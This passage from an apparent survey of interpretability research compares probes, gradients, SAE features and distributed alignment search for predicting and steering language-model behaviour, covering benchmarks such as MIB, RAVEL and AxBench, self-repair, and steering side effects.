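The *Stein residual* $s$ measures the difference between the slope across inputs and the model's average sensitivity at each input, which can differ when the output follows a curve. The *omitted-variable term* $c$ measures the difference between what normally changes along with the probe's reading and what the edit changes. The *edit-gradient covariance* $e$ arises when the edit is larger on inputs where the model is more, or less, sensitive to it. It is zero for steering that adds the same vector every time,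 but often nonzero for ablation, which removes a different amount on each input.

In the opening example, the edit is $\bar u = (0, 1)$, but unit 1 normally rises with unit 2, so $v = (1, 1)$. The gradient is (2, 0) everywhere, so $v\cdot\gamma = 2$ and $\bar u\cdot\gamma = 0$. The omitted-variable term therefore accounts for the whole gap of 2. The table adds two examples from the paper in which a different term is responsible for the gap.

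| Output | Inputs | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | First-order effect α | s | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | x₂ always equals x₁ | raise x₂ by 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x³ | −1 or 1 | raise x by 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| x²/4 | 0 or 2 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the third row, the ablation has an effect only when x is 2, which is also where the model is most sensitive.

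### How large is the gap in language models?

Guo and colleagues tested one SAE in each of four models on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, completing antonyms and adding numbers. Each probe was a linear regression that predicted the output, the log-probability of the right answer, from the activations along one feature's direction at the last token.

They first selected features with FDFI, a statistical importance score that tries to account for correlations between features. The first-order effect of steering these features was typically only 3 to 5% of the probe's slope. Noisy slopes probably don't explain this low ratio, because when the researchers simulated 20,000 datasets in which the steering effect and the slope differed only by noise, the typical ratio was never as low as the observed one. The evidence that the effect and the slope have opposite signs is weaker. Their signs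 were opposite in 27 of the 141 cases where both clearly differed from zero.

The researchers then ablated single features and compared the results with both predictions.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
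| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Gradients matched the sign of the real effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and probes in 17 to 35%. The probes scored below chance only because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as a miss. Many features are active early in the prompt but never at the last token, the only one the probe reads. Ablating such a feature doesn't change the probe's reading, so the probe predicts no effect.

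A probe that averages over all the tokens in the prompt is a fairer comparison. It almost never predicted zero, but its predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average, and were typically 3 to 18 times too large. The choice of token therefore explains much but not all of the probes' poor score on signs.

One prompt shows how this can affect the choice of features. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403. Ablating the top-ranked one changed the activations four times as much but raised the probability to only 0.353. Gradients predicted both results closely.

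The researchers chose this case after seeing their overall results. Their selection rule required gradients to have done better than FDFI, and only this case qualified. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd feature raised the right answer's probability by only about 0.01. The chosen case illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

A more informative comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task. The researchers steered each selected feature by an amount equal to its highest activation, then checked which score had ranked the most influential feature first. The first-order effect did so in 16 combinations, FDFI in three and the probe's slope in one. Random choice would do so in about three. However, the researchers calculated the gradients and measured the effects on the same prompts.

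On new prompts, ablating sets of features chosen by gradients had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. The gradient-chosen sets also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 combinations, but their average advantage over FDFI was not statistically significant after accounting for variation between tasks. A larger effect is not always better, because an edit can also damage the rest of the model's output. Steering benchmarks try to measure this damage.

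### When a first-order estimate fails

Like attribution patching, the first-order estimate can be wrong when an edit changes an activation a lot. In the third row of the examples table, setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one input and has no effect on the other. The real average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicts, but the first-order estimate is twice as large. The three-term formula explains why the two predictions differ, but it can't show which is closer to the result of a real edit.

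In the experiments, the first-order estimate was usually closer to the real effect than the probe's slope was. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI's features by their highest activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size in 4 to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that strength, this happened in 65 to 74% of cases, but even then the estimate was closer than the slope at least 95% of the time.

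Estimates for single units can also miss backups, like the backup mover in the invented circuit. An ablation with little effect can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the unit, as in the opening example, or that another unit can do the same job.

### Selective neurons are not always important ones

The same ambiguity affects earlier work on image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

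$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then measured each unit's importance by ablating it and recording how much the network's error rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the others.

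Morcos and colleagues point out that they tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. A unit that detects horizontal edges may respond equally to dogs and cars, yet both classifications could depend on it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports Ukita's finding that ablating units highly selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. The result for classes may therefore not apply to neurons or SAE features that detect simpler concepts.

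A unit that predicts a behaviour may also fail to change it because other units carry the same information. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up study confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when many units were removed together, as one would expect if selective units were redundant.

### Self-repair

Language models can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call *self-repair*. The backup heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 small are an example. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's *direct effect*, the amount it adds directly to the answer's logit, with the total change in that logit when they ablate the component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating the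 head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

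Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text too, in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation occurs because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If the remaining 9.5 grows by 2%, the new logit is 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

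Other compensation comes from components that oppose the ablated one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron looks like a backup, although it has only stopped cancelling part of the head's effect.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons' activations in steps. A "dose" of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between the two.

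For each later unit $r$, they tested whether its contribution to the right answer follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose and the other two numbers are constants. Suppose they are 0.5 and −1.5. The unit then contributes −1 normally and 0.5 at a dose of 0. This looks like a rescue, but the unit was responding to the same signal all along. A true backup would stay constant until the signal had fallen far enough, then switch on.

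Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit those points. In the circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, and all seven were opposing heads.

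This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the true-or-false task, but the researchers chose the later units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. Rushing and Nanda saw the greatest variation on general text, which the new study didn't cover. If compensation is usually linear, a gradient should already include it, because the gradient accounts for every later component's response. A gradient would miss a backup that only switches on after a failure.

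The idea of a dose also shows why setting a neuron to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 on both statements removes the difference. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would.

Self-repair is less of a problem when researchers only need to find the main parts of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a component's importance often won't change whether it is selected, unless it is near the cutoff.

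### From information to mechanism

Hu and colleagues distinguish four claims that are easy to confuse in these experiments: that information is present, that the model uses it, that a unit has a particular role, and that several roles fit together in a particular way. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same problem for decades.

Unit 2 in the opening example shows only that information is present. Similarly, researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Showing that a network uses the information requires an intervention such as amnesic probing.

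Even a large effect doesn't establish a unit's role. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt the bird's song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss also disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor measure of what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a unit is supposed to perform, then predicting which later activations should change and which should not. The straight line in the study of self-repair is a prediction of this kind.

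Researchers often have to disturb several parts at once to learn how they work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of a region in its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and help restore the other, which silencing one half at a time could not have shown.

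## Which units let one concept be changed without changing others?

To control a model, researchers need a unit they can change to alter one concept and leave everything else the same, not just a unit that affects the output. They can test this if they first say exactly what the output should be after the change.

### Swapping a carry

The MIB benchmark has one track for comparing methods of finding circuits and another for this kind of test. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a language model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, working out whether there is a carry, and adding the carry to the tens digits. They write this hypothesis as a *causal model*, an explicit algorithm whose intermediate results are variables that researchers can set by hand. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, the answer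 is 32 instead of 42.

An *interchange intervention* uses activation patching to make the same change inside the network. While the network computes 17 + 25, researchers replace the activations of the units that supposedly hold the carry with those units' activations from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 supports the hypothesis. If the answer is still 42, the swap had no effect, and if it is 77, the swap copied the whole second problem. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same answer after the swap.

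### Learning which direction to swap

The carry may share hidden dimensions with other quantities. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, and the model represents the sum of the tens digits along (0.8, −0.6) and the carry along (0.6, 0.8). For 17 + 25, the tens digits add up to 3 and the carry is 1, so the vector is (3.0, −1.0). For 30 + 47, the tens digits add up to 7 and the carry is 0, so the vector is (5.6, −4.2).

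| Copied from 30 + 47 | Resulting vector | Sum of tens digits | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3.0, −1.0) | 3 | 1 |
| first coordinate | (5.6, −1.0) | 5.08 | 2.56 |
| second coordinate | (3.0, −4.2) | 4.92 | −1.56 |
| whole vector | (5.6, −4.2) | 7 | 0 |
| carry direction | (2.4, −1.8) | 3 | 0 |

Copying either coordinate changes both quantities. If the ones digit is stored elsewhere, copying the whole vector gives 72. Only a swap along the carry direction gives 32.

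*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions. If $h_b$ is the activation vector on the original input and $h_s$ the one on the other input, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b),$$

where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $P$ until the output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible. DAS therefore needs more supervision than a probe, which only needs labelled examples. It needs an algorithm and pairs of inputs with the answer that each swap should produce.

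### What MIB found

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Replacing the position with its value from another question should therefore have a different effect from replacing the letter. Suppose the original question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is right. The other question labels them K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. Replacing the position should change the answer from C to A, the fourth label in the original question. Replacing the letter should change it to D.

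Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that choose among existing units. These units can be hidden dimensions, SAE features or principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). *Masking* uses the same training pairs as DAS to learn which of these units to swap. The simplest baseline copies the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues used only inputs that the model answers correctly, and at each layer they kept the best of a few token positions.

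The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions. The last row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), which added a random subspace as a baseline.

| Method | Answer, Gemma 2 | Position, Gemma 2 | Carry, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
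| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked hidden dimensions | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 18 (27) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

DAS has the highest average for both multiple-choice variables, and SAE features do worse than the hidden dimensions they are supposed to improve on. But DAS does not lead at the best layer for the answer variable, where masked hidden dimensions reach 99% and copying the whole vector reaches 100%. That perfect score is little evidence that copying isolates the variable, because the last token's vector already contains the finished answer near the end of the model, and copying the whole vector transfers it.

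Masking scores slightly higher than DAS on the carry in Gemma 2, but no method does well. In half of MIB's addition pairs, the swap should always change the answer. The other half are random, and the swap should change the answer in about half of those. A swap that does nothing is therefore right on about a quarter of all pairs, which is what the random subspace scored. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits and may not use a carry at all. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the models could store the carry nonlinearly, in which case none of these methods would find it.

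MIB concludes that SAE features are no better than "neurons", but it uses that word for hidden dimensions, in this case those of the residual stream, and not for MLP neurons. The result doesn't show that individual hidden dimensions are meaningful, because a mask can combine any number of them.

The scores for DAS may be too low. Muratore and Mathis developed a method that learns the same kind of subspace without a runnable causal model. Researchers only list the possible answers and state how a swap should change them, and the method takes the expected answer from the language model. It scored 95% on the answer variable in Gemma 2, compared with 88% for DAS, but the two methods performed about equally when given the same data and amount of training.

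Their method also shows that correct labels can be the wrong training target. A swap that transfers the model's actual state should transfer its wrong answers too. In 111 pairs where the model had answered the second question wrongly, swapping a subspace trained on the model's own answer probabilities transferred the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

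### Changing a city's continent but not its language

RAVEL, which is part of MIB, is the most direct test of whether a method can change one concept alone. Its prompts ask about a city's continent, country or language. If we replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's inside the model, the model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia" but still say that people in Paris speak French. The table gives each method's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last two rows give results that Arad and colleagues report for methods from the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition.

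| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Masked hidden dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Masked SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| DAS trained with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS trained with a single nonlinearity | 84 | 70 | 72 |

A swap that does nothing should score about 50% on this test, because half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the researchers swap and half ask about another one. On average, SAE features do no better than that for the country, and DAS is only eight points better. The results for Gemma 2 are similar, with 57% for DAS and 49% for SAE features. At the best layers, DAS scores between 64% and 85% on the three attributes in the two models.

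*PLOT* (2026) recommends separate scores for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should stay the same. A single average can't show whether a method fails to change the chosen attribute or changes the others as well.

The two competition methods, both from one team, improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points. They pass the features through a nonlinear function during training, and the simpler version did as well as the one with a full neural network. Since the function is only used in training, the gain may come from a better search for directions, and doesn't show that the model stores these attributes nonlinearly. The simpler version also didn't help with the carry in Llama, where it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%.

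### A swap that works through an unused pathway

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted output, which may not be the one the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this can happen. In one example, a tiny network turns an input $x$ into the vector $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with the input but isn't used to compute the output, while the second is used but is always zero.

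Say we run the network on 1 and want to swap in the value from a run on 3. The vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). A swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + \tfrac{3-1}{2}\,(1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1),$$

and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as predicted. The swap took the information from a coordinate that nothing reads and used it to activate one that is normally silent. It never touched the coordinate that does the work.

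*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a similar case in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects. A swap along one direction in an MLP block lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the block's whole output raised it by only 8%. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of DAS, reply that such effects can still be meaningful. Even if they are right, a model that behaves as predicted after a swap could still be using a different mechanism on ordinary inputs.

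### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz found a more general version of the problem. DAS often changes the output more than copying the whole vector does, even though the whole vector contains the learned direction. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

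Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activation vectors and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, copying everything has an effect of $w \cdot \Delta$, and copying along a unit direction $d$ has an effect of $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. Suppose $w$ and $\Delta$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. Copying everything then has an effect of 0.2, which is the sum of 0.6 from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ and −0.4 from the remaining directions. Ordinary DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to find the halfway direction even if another direction represents the concept better.

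On a set of movie reviews, DAS had three times the effect of copying the whole vector just before the output of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Training DAS instead to match the whole vector's effect, with a penalty for exceeding it, removed most of the excess. Across six models, copying the whole vector had no clear effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region, but DAS had one at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, typically about 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

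This affects how we should read DAS's score of 88% for the answer variable in MIB. Copying the whole vector scores only 63% there, although it transfers everything the model has computed at that position. DAS may score higher because it isolates the answer from other information that interferes. Part of its lead could also be an excess of this kind, which may or may not show up in accuracy and can't be measured by it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place, which takes only a few extra runs. Where the whole vector has no effect, they advise against treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses that site.

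### Could the search align any network with any algorithm?

DAS is limited to linear directions, and without this limit the test can become meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently powerful nonlinear maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. Roughly, such a map can carry out the algorithm itself by recovering the input from the activations, calculating whatever the hypothesis requires, and choosing activations that lead to the predicted output. A perfect score would then give no information about the network. Arad and colleagues give the same warning about the nonlinear methods in the competition.

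One reply is to keep the map linear, as DAS does. Muratore and Mathis chose a linear map for this reason. The choice is justified only if models store concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables nonlinearly. This gives the assumption some support, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss variables stored nonlinearly.

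Using a linear map is also not enough to prevent these problems, since both the unused pathway and the excess effects occur even with a single linear direction. A practical check is to test a learned direction on new inputs. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option and then changed the option labels. With lowercase letters, every learned subspace still worked perfectly. When the original question used digits as labels, the swap succeeded on fewer than half of the pairs, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The subspace seems to hold the position, but the model doesn't always rely on it alone.

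### Steering without a second input

An interchange intervention swaps in a value from a second input that already has it, but someone steering a model usually wants to name the value directly. Muratore and Mathis attached the same kind of learned controller to several subspaces and used it to request a particular option in multiple-choice questions. The model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time with a subspace trained for both swapping and steering, 83.9% with principal components, 81.7% with a subspace from DAS and 34.2% with a random subspace. So the best subspace for swapping is not necessarily the best for steering.

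*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods on a much wider range of concepts. It uses 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote examples containing each concept, and every method that learns from labels got 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

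In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers tried to make it include the concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

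| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but the researchers tested it on only 20 concepts in the smaller model.

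The probe detects concepts about as well as any method, but its direction is worse for steering than the SAE feature. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Both results fit the argument by Guo and colleagues that observed activations don't determine the effect of an edit.

The detection scores are not very impressive, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Evidently, the vocabulary of the generated texts revealed their concepts. The 0.695 for SAE features looks worse in comparison, but the concepts came from automatic descriptions of those same features. If a description is wrong, the SAE feature is tested on a concept it never represented, while the other methods learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions account for at least part of the result.

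### Choosing SAE features that steer well

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation on two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They started from the features and looked for a concept to match each one, using posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicts the tag. They dropped rare tags and any features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the best 50 matches per forum.

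On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, but prompting remained better. Random features with their published descriptions gave roughly the same poor results as in AxBench, so the improvement isn't due to a different way of running the benchmark. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their published descriptions, so part of the gain comes from choosing better features, not only from better labels.

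Given this result, AxBench is no longer good evidence that SAE directions are inherently weak for steering. However, AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method can produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the whole dictionary and keep the features that match a label best. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept may find that none of the 50 features they kept matches it.

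The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, not the new labels. The new labels seem easier, since prompting improved on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one for all. According to its paper, however, AxBench chose a strength for each concept, so choosing strengths individually probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

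Their examples show why a high concept rating isn't enough. With a feature for China turned up, the model was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept and zero for relevance. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5 in total. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage".

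### Steering one concept and measuring the others

AxBench would penalise the guide to Beijing, but it wouldn't notice if a feature for China also made the answer more negative or moved it into the past tense. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested for such side effects. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for four concepts:

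- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. This let them test whether a method confuses concepts that are correlated in its training data.

#### Finding the concepts

The researchers trained probes and several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each value of each concept, they found the feature whose activation correlates best with the label, then averaged these correlations. Probes did better than SAEs, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Their scores were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and fell after that.

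One type of SAE, the SSAE, is trained on the differences between activations for the two sentences in each pair. It was usually among the best SAEs, and its scores stayed about the same even when the two concepts always occurred together. Public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences, so a special dataset may not be necessary.

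Two further scores describe how features and concepts match up. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of feature $i$ for predicting concept $j$. *Disentanglement* is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij},$$

with each feature's importances scaled to add up to 1. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature that predicts only one concept scores 1, one that predicts two equally well scores 0.5, and one that predicts all four equally well scores 0. *Completeness* is the same calculation for one concept across all features, so it is high if a single feature does all the work.

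Most SAE features responded to only one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness), and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. This seems promising for steering, because turning up a feature that responds only to tense might change tense too little, but one would not expect it to affect sentiment.

#### Changing the concepts

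The researchers then steered the best feature for each value by setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The target concept usually increased, but many unrelated concepts changed too.

*Selectivity* here is the size of the change in the target value divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table gives average selectivity, with the best case in brackets, for two levels of correlation in the training data.

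| SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma 2, 0.1 | Gemma 2, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A score of 0.25 means that the other values together changed four times as much as the target. That is partly because there are seven to nine other values, and partly because a shift from active to passive voice counts as a change in both. A feature that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so the features do favour their targets, but unrelated values still change about half as much as the target on average. More correlated training data didn't consistently increase these side effects, so they aren't simply due to the SAE confusing two concepts that occurred together.

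Another possible cause is that features interfere with each other. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added up the effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of the past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 0.5, and another raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1. With no interaction, steering both raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1.5, but the first feature still isn't selective because it changes both concepts. Researchers therefore can't show that two concepts are independent just by showing that their features don't interact.

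The experiment is limited to simple sentences and four concepts. It also steers at five times the highest activation, which is far outside the normal range and may cause side effects that gentler steering would avoid. The probes read the model's last layer, not the text it writes, so a change in their readings may not always be visible in the text.

The steering results in the table cover only SAE features, so we don't know whether DAS directions would do better on the same four concepts. RAVEL suggests they might, because its scores are higher for methods that leave other attributes unchanged, and DAS scored higher than SAE features. But DAS learns to preserve only the attributes its training pairs cover. A direction that changes a city's continent without changing its language could still change the tone of the answer, and neither RAVEL nor AxBench would detect that change.
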